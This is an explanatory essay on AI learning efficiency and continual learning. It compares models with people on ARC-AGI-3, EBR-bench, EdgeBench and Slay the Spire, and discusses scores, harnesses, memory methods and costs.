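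People also choose what to learn. The analyst asked about the entries that puzzled her and skipped the ones she understood, whereas a model in pretraining reads whatever comes next. In theory, a learner that picks its own examples can need far fewer of them. Gwern doubts that this explains much about children, who will watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game more or less at random. Adults are probably better at choosing. One participant in a LessWrong discussion points out that people also get feedback on exactly what they got wrong, and expects model training to become more like this.

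IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) reports that Induction Labs trained a model on experience it had found for itself, and that the model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of command-line tasks that the company had kept out of training. This shows that self-chosen experience can produce a strong model in one area. To show that it also makes learning more efficient, the company would still have to compare the model with a copy trained on the same amount of experience selected by people.

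### The cost of one more skill

Most of these explanations are about how a learner gets a general education, but the lender needs to know how many examples it takes to teach a trained model a new skill, compared with an educated adult.

Both sides are more confident than the evidence warrants. In the research on data efficiency, the closest thing to support for Patel's argument is an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who gave an already trained model more mathematics. By training on the same text repeatedly and combining several models, they got a better result from 4 billion tokens than the usual method got from 73 billion. But 4 billion tokens is still about as many words as twenty people encounter growing up, and it covered only one subject. Mehta and colleagues' customer-support model still failed most new tasks after 16,000 practice attempts.

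Both of those experiments changed the model's weights. When a model only has to use what is in its input, it can need very few examples. A frontier model will often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, or use a new programming tool correctly after reading its manual once. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models (Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2) were the first to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game, and that they improved almost as much as people did. So although a model's initial training takes 50,000 times as much data as a person's upbringing, the gap in learning something new was small, at least on that game.

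A board game has clear rules and a definite result, so this may not carry over to office work. But it fits a pattern in which models need little data to learn a skill that mostly rearranges what they already know and fits into their input, and much more data otherwise. A model could probably learn to write the analyst's risk summary from little data, since the format combines familiar accounting in an unfamiliar order. Learning to judge which borrowers will recover may be harder, because the lender has had few in serious trouble for the model to learn from.

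## Learning an unfamiliar task within one session

Comparing how quickly people and models learn requires tasks that neither has practised. Chollet has been designing such tasks since 2019. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. By this definition, if two learners have the same starting knowledge and practice, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

Chollet's tests, the ARC-AGI series, limit practice by giving only a few examples or by counting moves. Prior knowledge is harder to control, since a model may have been trained on much of the internet. The tests therefore rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from early childhood. It includes knowing that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The tasks leave out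 words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go", so the text a model was trained on should help it very little.

### From grid puzzles to games

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules and take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry in 2025 solved 24 per cent of them. The 2026 winner solved 91.25 per cent.

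These scores may overstate how well the systems learn. o3 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A developer could go further by having a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the correct ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit Chollet co-founded to run the tests, believes something like this happened with both series, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model reasoned that the number 3 meant green. The number does stand for green in ARC-AGI puzzles, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test.

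### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The third series, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The launch prompt stated that the model was playing a game and that its goal was to win, but didn't explain how the game worked or what winning involved.

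ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint. A player has to discover this by pressing keys, realize that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the top-left corner, and then plan the moves. The first level of each game is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers rejected levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries. They also wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. To check this, they treated two of their games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its annual competition.

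ARC Prize tested people on the games by inviting members of the public to 90-minute sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each and without instructions. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

The human score of 100 per cent in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) means that some people can finish each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. The counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* show that players completed 145 of 342 attempts at the public games, or 42 per cent. All ten players who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest.

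The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. For each level it completes, the basic formula is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the ratio is 0.1, and squaring it gives a score of 1 per cent. A model that needs 20 actions scores 25 per cent. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes a model for trying things at random until something works. In its own test runs, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so it would stop the first model at 50 actions, and that model would score zero.

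The human baseline was originally the second-best player's result on each level. ARC Prize then noticed that in at least one game an unlucky early choice could put the best result out of reach, so a single lucky player could set an unfair standard. It now uses the median player among those who completed the level. A model can earn extra credit for beating that player, but the ratio is capped at 1.15. Later levels carry more weight, and a model can't make up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others.

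Each level's median includes only people who completed it, so the baseline describes a typical successful player. The average tester would do much worse, scoring an estimated 48 per cent on the public games according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

### Scores from March to December 2026

ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same plain interface and lets it carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called a provider adapter, uses the developer's own features for managing a model's memory. The main scores on the private games are:

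| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
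| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The June score comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By then ARC Prize had changed its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and it didn't retest earlier models, so the new prompt may account for some of that small rise. The 30.2 per cent figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and both September results come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score in November, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the other late figures.

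OpenAI's choice of which scores to report hardly matters for this test. ARC Prize ran Astra with the adapter at six levels of reasoning effort, and the lowest score was 96.7 per cent. Some people had suspected OpenAI of choosing its most flattering numbers. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) found that the company's figure for Astra rose from 98.6 per cent in a draft to 99.99 per cent in the published announcement.

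Systems that anyone can download have also done well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, using a system that runs offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. It ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card for nine hours. As it played, it tested guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files. It didn't train on the test games, but Frieder designed it for this competition, so its score is weaker evidence of general adaptability than a score from a general-purpose model.

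With the adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games. It reports that once leading models have worked out the rules, they usually play about as efficiently as people.

Counting actions favours models in one respect, because a model can reason at length before each move without adding to the count, whereas a person may find it easier to press a key and see what happens. The human players also had no scratch pad. But a person sees the shapes on the screen at a glance, while a model gets each frame as text and has to interpret 4,096 cells.

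### Astra's shorthand

Astra kept track of the games in a compact notation it made up as it played. In one game with extending arms, it wrote "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…" to record the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of the arms. It wrote plans in the same style, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts to move. In another game it noted "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing.

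The notes describe how the game works, so Astra could use them to plan moves it hadn't tried. They are also short, which matters when a model can carry only its notes from one turn to the next. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 had translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections before Astra did, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and denser.

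In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, one for combat, one for moving patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. The lender's analyst made a similar check when she compared her totals with the ledger. A model that checks its own predictions can detect errors in its theory before anyone corrects it.

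Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he calls the result vindicating but says the key question is how robust the ability is, which nobody outside OpenAI yet knows.

### Poor learning or lost memory?

In May, the low scores looked like a failure to learn. ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found three common problems. The models identified what a key did but didn't work out how to use it. In the paint game, Opus had discovered rotating and dipping by its sixth move, but it never combined them to copy the pattern. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Breakout or Tetris. They sometimes passed a level without working out why. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported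 its character, then got stuck on the second level, where that theory no longer worked.

In July, OpenAI found another possible cause. Its models write private reasoning before each reply, but the official harness discarded it after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still had access to its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

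OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote a sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six. Both tests used the same weights, so the original score understated what Sol could learn when it could remember.

Memory may not explain all the earlier failures. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness from Duke University that lets a model search its past moves by running code. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, but on another it scored 0 per cent with or without the harness. Better support would evidently have let the older model solve some games but not others. Forgetting also seems unlikely to explain a mistake such as taking a new game for Breakout.

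The later scores suggest that the models themselves improved a lot. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months. Both models lost their private reasoning between moves, but Astra coped much better, perhaps partly because it wrote better notes.

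It is less clear which part of the adapter helps Astra so much. With the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none" and 62.7 per cent at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 96.7 and 98.6 per cent at the same effort levels. If lost reasoning were the only problem, the adapter should have helped little when reasoning was turned off. Perhaps better handling of the game's history accounts for much of the gain. OpenAI's July test can't settle this, because the company reported only the combined effect of its two settings.

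Whether the standard score or the adapter score matters more to the lender depends on the job. For a task that fits into one session, the adapter score is the better guide, because the lender would presumably use the developer's own memory features and wouldn't ask the analyst to forget her reasoning after every spreadsheet entry. The standard score measures whether a model can choose what to write down for a successor that remembers nothing. Offices need this skill too, for example when an employee leaves notes for whoever takes over a case.

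People may also build their own understanding of the games into a harness. To illustrate this risk, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to all users and nobody developed them for the test. MINT Research adds that he ruled out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark. OpenAI's settings meet these conditions, since its ordinary products use them too.

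### How much of the jump is adaptability

The main evidence that Astra adapts well comes from the private games. Their designers tried to make them unlike both the public games and each other, and Astra had to discover the rules and goal of each one. It did so in fewer moves than successful human players needed. A model that had only memorized solutions to the public games couldn't have done this.

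But it might have learned what such games tend to be like. A developer could use the 25 public games as patterns, generate thousands more and reward a model for winning them. The model would then start a private game already expecting, for instance, that a pattern in the corner is probably a target. The ARC Prize Foundation warned about this in April and said it would try to report only models that developers had not specially prepared. There seems to be no public evidence that OpenAI trained Astra this way, but outsiders can't rule it out without knowing its training data. Similar practice helped Singh and colleagues' small model with new tasks of the same kind, but nobody knows how much it would help with other kinds.

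The private games could also leak, because ARC Prize has to send them through the developer's servers to test a commercial model. Its testing policy bars developers from keeping the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. Such leakage can't easily explain Tufa Labs' 72.56 per cent, because the competition uses a separate set of games that never goes to those servers. Leaks are also hard to detect by comparing public and private scores, because ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. It described the private ones as much harder in its April paper, but its later policy says the public ones are.

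Another reason for caution is that Astra improved far more on these games than elsewhere. Its score with the standard harness was eight times Sol's, but the two models scored almost the same on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. TNW reports that Astra did worse than Sol on some parts of the index, including banking support and scientific programming. This may mean that Astra isn't a much better learner in general, though most of the index's tests rely heavily on knowledge and skills that models already have, so a better learner wouldn't necessarily score much higher.

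Astra may really be able to learn the games, but they are small and simple. An action always has the same effect in the same situation, the goal never changes, and it is obvious when the player has finished a level. The analyst's search for the late lease payments was somewhat similar, since she spotted an effect, guessed at a rule and checked it. But she got no confirmation that she had found the right explanation, and she can't undo the mistake if she misjudges a borrower. Each game is also new, so the scores don't show whether a model would get better with practice over many of them.

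Astra also costs more than human players. ARC Prize paid people $115 a session plus $5 for each game they finished. They tried about nine games each, so an attempt cost $12.78 before bonuses. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, roughly 27 times as much. Because people often fail, the cost per finished game is a fairer comparison. If players finish 42 per cent of their games, as they did with the public set, a session produces almost four finished games for about $134, or $35 each. By that measure, Astra costs about ten times as much as a person.

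ARC Prize also gives a much lower figure for people, 0.067 cents per attempt, which counts only what the brain's energy use would cost as electricity. That figure might interest someone comparing brains with computers, but it leaves out the salary the lender has to pay its analyst.

The gap in cost may not last. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system from July that scored 99 per cent on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 a game. Its builder reported the score himself and could study the games while designing the system, so the result isn't comparable to that of a person seeing them for the first time. Still, it suggests that most of Astra's cost isn't necessary to play the games.

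ARC Prize said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. After testing Astra, it called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization", but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Marcus agrees, and suspects that Astra will have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

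The foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal says it will include tasks that require genuinely new ideas. Most office jobs don't require those. The lender would learn more from a test of ordinary but messy work, where the records are incomplete, the goal is vague and nobody confirms that the answer is right.

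## Improving with practice and keeping what was learned

The ARC-AGI-3 scores can't show whether a model's fiftieth attempt at the same kind of work would go better than its first. The lender's analyst became much faster at risk summaries within a month. Firms count on this sort of improvement when they hire, and accept a few slow weeks at the start to get it.

### Patel's editors and Mowshowitz's reply

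In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that models don't improve with practice, and that this was partly why large companies had found little use for them. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast, such as ones to clean up transcripts and pick out clips. He gave the models five out of ten for this work, which he found impressive, but they stayed at five. He could keep adjusting the prompt, but he couldn't give general feedback and watch a model get better over the following months. His human editors did get better, by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, and nobody had to build a training environment for each part of their job.

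A model could already do a rough job of rewriting his transcripts, but he still hired a person to do it. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more data on office tasks.

Patel considered whether a model could train itself. A model told that an episode's opening was slow might invent practice problems with checkable answers and train on those. He thought this would be very hard to build and might not suit many kinds of feedback. Greenblatt, replying under Patel's essay, said that people don't learn on the job that way. They notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and a model could do the same with a colleague's comments or its own checks. For the podcast tasks, he thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, but no company offered an easy way to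 do this. He also thought most useful tasks had other bottlenecks, since models in 2025 couldn't yet match a programmer given three hours. Models now finish much longer jobs, so a failure to learn along the way probably matters more than it did then.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replied that Patel had barely started. Besides better examples and comments in the code, he suggested stored memories, small sets of extra weights to capture a user's preferences, and occasional retraining of the whole model. A firm could also train a model for one narrow job and have it pass anything unfamiliar to a supervisor, as new employees do. He quotes an estimate that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, with a little under half of that learning done on the job, but this is a guess by Claude Opus and not a measurement.

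Most of these remedies rely on someone other than the model to do the hard part. Patel would have to choose the examples, notice which optimization needs a comment, and decide when to retrain. The analyst's manager did very little of this for her. Several tests from 2026 measure whether a model can manage its own learning.

### Where a model can keep its experience

A deployed model's experience can go into its input, into files, or into new weights that someone trains. Each method tends to fail in its own way:

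| Method | What the model can reuse | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Longer input | The full record of earlier work | Irrelevant old material gets in the way |
| Written notes | Facts, rules and plans | Notes contradict each other or miss the general lesson |
| Compaction | A summary of the record | The summary leaves out the reason for a decision |
| Saved tools | Scripts that repeat a procedure | Conditions change and the script no longer works |
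| Further training | Knowledge and habits in the weights | Older skills get worse |

Keeping everything in the input sounds safest, but two tests disagree about how much it helps. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of day-long tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 did better with room for a million tokens than with room for 200,000. The difference was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. On Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which has models play a board game repeatedly, the same model did slightly better when the software compacted its history at 250,000 tokens instead of waiting until the input was about 90 per cent full. Other models varied a lot:

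| Model | Effect of compacting early, in objectives out of 21 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −2.5 |

Perhaps the early details of a single long project stay useful, while a full record of old games mostly distracts. In any case, a lender would need to test on its own work whether more room helps.

A model that loses the record of its reasoning can also cost more to run, because it has to work things out again. Willison reports that Astra's run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the one that kept its reasoning.

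Saving tools avoids some of this repeated work. If a model writes a script to find late lease payments, it doesn't have to rediscover the method next month. But the script may depend on the ledger's column names and fail, perhaps silently, when new accounting software changes them. Singh and colleagues' altered tasks were hard for much the same reason.

Companies also sell dedicated memory systems. Parth Asawa and colleagues tested some of these in Continual Learning Bench, whose six domains include database querying and demand forecasting. They measured how much a system gained from its earlier experience, so a model couldn't score well just by being strong at the start. bhavsarpratik reports in *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement* that plain in-context learning beat the dedicated memory products. Asawa's team used models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so newer models may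 make better use of such products.

Further training is the only one of these methods that changes the model itself, and it risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning something new. Suppose a tiny model predicts how many days late an invoice will be by adding one number for the type of invoice and another for the office that sent it. It has learned to add 1 for leases, 1 for the northern office and 0 for head office, so it correctly predicts that northern leases will be 2 days late. Its developers then train it on leases from head office, which are 3 days late. This raises the lease number to 3 but leaves the northern number at 1, because the new data includes no northern invoices. The model now predicts that northern leases will be 4 days late, although they are still only 2 days late.

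The model could have learned both lessons. Weights of 3 for leases and −1 for the northern office would have got every case right, and training on a mixture of old and new invoices would have produced them. Large models use the same weights for far more skills, so it is harder to predict which skills new training will damage. The lender also couldn't easily mix in old material, because it doesn't have the data its model was originally trained on.

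Developers have a strong reason to solve this anyway. Patel points out that copies of a model could pool what they learn in different jobs, which people can't do. He thinks a model with this ability might become superintelligent quite quickly without further improvement in algorithms.

### Ten playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to detect learning on the job. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The game is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorized it, and it needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision is unlikely to explain a low score. The test covers the first five days of the game's campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours to play. A player can complete up to 21 objectives, but has to discover what they are.

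In the current version, a model plays ten times, and its score is the better of the last two playthroughs. The model is told this, so it can use the first eight to explore. It has the rulebook and a directory for notes. Those notes are its only way to keep specific information when compaction shortens its history.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. Some models played 30 times, and their scores stayed roughly flat, far below an experienced human player's 20 objectives. Newer models scored somewhat higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

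They kept making the same tactical mistake. In this game, damage is called fatigue and removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out, so a careless player loses time as well as health.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | about 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | about 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | about 5.3 |

The models also explored very little. Before each playthrough, a player builds a deck of 24 cards, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. There are eight practice games that don't count, so a sensible player would use them to try several decks. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, but each model used the same type in at least half of its practice games, and in some cases in all of them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the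 newer Opus 4.8.

Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, but this raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives. The small gain suggested that better notes alone wouldn't fix the problem, because the models also had trouble applying advice. Epoch AI's later, more detailed guide, which recommended a specific deck and gave steps to follow, helped more. At the lender, that would be the difference between telling a new analyst to watch out for leases and giving her a checklist. The models were better at following specific steps than at turning general advice into good play, but someone who already knew the game had to write those steps.

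### Measuring the gain from practice

A high score after ten games may only mean that a model was good at the first one. Epoch AI therefore runs each model again with two playthroughs, both of which count, and tells it to do its best immediately. The learning score is

best of the last two games after eight practice games − best of two games without practice

Both halves use the better of two results, so luck should help them about equally.

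When an outside auditor reviewed the test at the end of July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives, almost a quarter of the maximum, from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3. Opus 5.5's gain is hard to reconcile with Ou's later report that three other models were the first to improve substantially, unless the gain came from an unusual setting. Epoch AI doesn't say which setting it was.

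Epoch AI had also changed the test since July, for instance by making it clearer to models that they had to find the objectives themselves. This makes raw scores from different months hard to compare. The learning score is less affected by these changes because it compares a model with itself.

To see how people learn the game, Epoch AI recruited 15 people from its benchmark designers' personal and professional networks. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25 per cent bonus for reaching 10 objectives and another for reaching 15. They used a text interface much like the models' and also had ten playthroughs, though they could declare early that their next two playthroughs would count. Epoch AI excluded the two people who dropped out from the results. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

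This is a small and probably unusual group. Some participants already knew the game, which would raise their scores but leave them less to learn. If the two who left were struggling, excluding them also makes the average look better. Epoch AI measured people's learning by comparing their last two games with their first two, because it couldn't erase their memories. Since the first games didn't count, people may have experimented more in them, which would exaggerate their improvement, though Epoch AI found no sign in the records that anyone had not taken those games seriously. Still, Ou is comparing two slightly different measures when he says that the newest models learn almost as much as people, and the measure used for people probably gives higher results.

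### Astra's card

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page for Benjamin Ou. A single card let it bypass much of the game's difficulty, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had played the card but hadn't made full use of it. The best human player had also found the trick.

Epoch AI called this a legitimate way to play but banned the card from later tests and removed it from the reference material. It wanted to measure learning across the whole game, not whether a model could find "one weird trick". It tested several other leading models without the card and found no significant change in their scores, so the ban mostly affects Astra.

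An employer would have good reason to count the discovery as learning. If the analyst found a feature in the lender's software that did half her work, her manager would let her use it rather than test her without it. Astra also did what the best human did in the same unfamiliar game, and nobody suggests that person failed to learn.

The perfect scores alone don't show whether Astra learned the trick through practice. It could look up cards from the start, so it might have worked this one out by reading the card's text and thinking about the rules. Comparing its results with and without the eight practice games, while the card was still allowed, would test this. If it used the trick equally well in both cases, it was reasoning well about an unfamiliar game, but if it needed several games to notice what the card could do, it was learning from experience.

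### How much the harness holds back

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review EBR-bench. The auditors praised the game as "extremely well constructed" but said the test was weaker because it drew out less than the models could do. Models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes about particular games instead of the long-term strategies they needed. The auditors wanted the software to make models reorganize their notes regularly, warn them before compaction, and time compaction to fall between games. They also suggested many more playthroughs.

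Epoch AI agreed that its test probably doesn't show the most that models can learn, but declined most of the suggestions. It thinks organizing their own notes and coping with compaction are among the abilities worth measuring in models. It did try 18 playthroughs, but dropped them because the extra games cost a lot and had little effect.

Both sides have a point, but for different customers. A large bank could hire engineers to build the auditors' version, with reminders and scheduled reviews. A small lender would probably use whatever came with the model, and EBR-bench is a better guide to what it would get. Models can take good notes without reminders in some settings, since ARC Prize found that Astra chose what to carry forward and wrote it down precisely.

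Epoch AI has also added a version in which a model can direct up to four subagents that play at the same time. It hoped this would stop models from trying one strategy over and over.

### Twelve hours on one task

EBR-bench covers one game. *EdgeBench*, which ByteDance Seed released in July 2026, has 134 tasks from six fields. Nineteen of the tasks are professional knowledge work, such as auditing insurance claims and planning risk budgets. Experts took an average of 57 hours on the tasks for which the researchers recorded times. A model works for at least 12 hours and can test its work along the way. It can also submit work to a separate judge, which checks it against hidden criteria and returns scores or comments.

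The researchers ran five models three times on each task and recorded the best score so far, out of 100. The averages rose quickly at first and then more slowly:

| Hours | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

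They found that a simple formula fits these averages very closely:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid/*t*)^β)

*S*(*t*) is the score after *t* hours, *S*max is the level the curve approaches, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how sharply the score rises. For Opus 4.8, an *S*max of 54.3, a *t*mid of 50 minutes and a β of 1.06 reproduce the published scores to within about 0.3 points. On that curve, a second twelve hours would add only about 1.5 points.

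The researchers explain the shape by treating a task as many small pieces of progress. Let *x* be the share that the model has achieved. Each piece makes others easier to reach, so progress speeds up as *x* grows, but it also slows down as fewer pieces remain. If harder pieces take multiplicatively longer to find, then progress depends on the logarithm of time:

d*x*/d(ln *t*) = β*x*(1 − *x*)

Solving this equation gives the formula. It describes averages, and on any one task a model may make no progress for hours and then improve suddenly. The close fit is weak evidence for the explanation, because three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the formula.

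A model's best-so-far score can't fall, and it tends to rise by luck alone as the model keeps trying. To separate luck from learning, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, both as one continuous run and as six fresh two-hour attempts. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the fresh attempts scored 36.1.

So the extra time did more than provide extra chances. But the continuous run kept its unfinished work as well as its lessons, so some of the 6.9 points may come from not having to rebuild a program every two hours. An analyst who returns to a half-written summary is ahead of one who starts again, even if neither has learned anything. Giving each fresh attempt the notes from earlier ones, but none of the work, would have shown how much the lessons alone helped.

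The amount of feedback would also be hard to match in an office, where a credit committee would not read hundreds of drafts. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried to reconstruct the signal from the first detection of gravitational waves, and submitted its work 224 times. *EdgeBench* reports that only 27 of those submissions raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point, though together they helped raise it from 42.8 to 67.0. The model seems to have learned well, since it split a large error into smaller parts and found which one lowered its score most.

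AI models' learning speed reportedly doubles about every three months. The estimate is based on how much different models gained in two hours on 18 tasks, chosen because the models began with similar scores, averaging about 7. GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Newer models didn't always submit more often, but more of their submissions were improvements.

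However, models with similar first scores may not have similar knowledge. A model that is better at programming might fix more problems in two hours because it already knows more fixes, even if it learns no more from each comment. The trend also can't continue for long, because the scale stops at 100. The trend is evidence that newer models use feedback better within a task, but it doesn't measure how quickly they learn lessons that last beyond it.

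### Better versions and better practice

Epoch AI's newer game test, SpireClimb, shows how large the progress between versions can be. Models have to play Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game, by clicking on the screen for long stretches without help. As Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, puts it, frontier models could barely win a few months earlier. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, these were the results by October:

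| Game and difficulty | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Top humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, base | 98% | – | – |
| Original, hardest | 17% | 20% | about 85% |
| Sequel, hardest | 35% | – | about 95% |

The original game is almost ten years old, so models have been trained on a lot of writing about it. The sequel came out in 2026, and Astra's higher score there suggests that it wasn't just repeating advice about the original, though the sequel's hardest setting is also easier. None of these figures measures improvement through practice, because the win rate rose when developers replaced one set of weights with another.

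A program can improve a great deal with practice when the experience changes its weights. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a Slay the Spire engine that began with almost no knowledge of the game and trained on a desktop computer for about a month. It then won 90 of 100 games with one character at the highest difficulty. By then it had played about 13.8 million games, which would take a person nearly 1,600 years of nonstop play at an hour per game.

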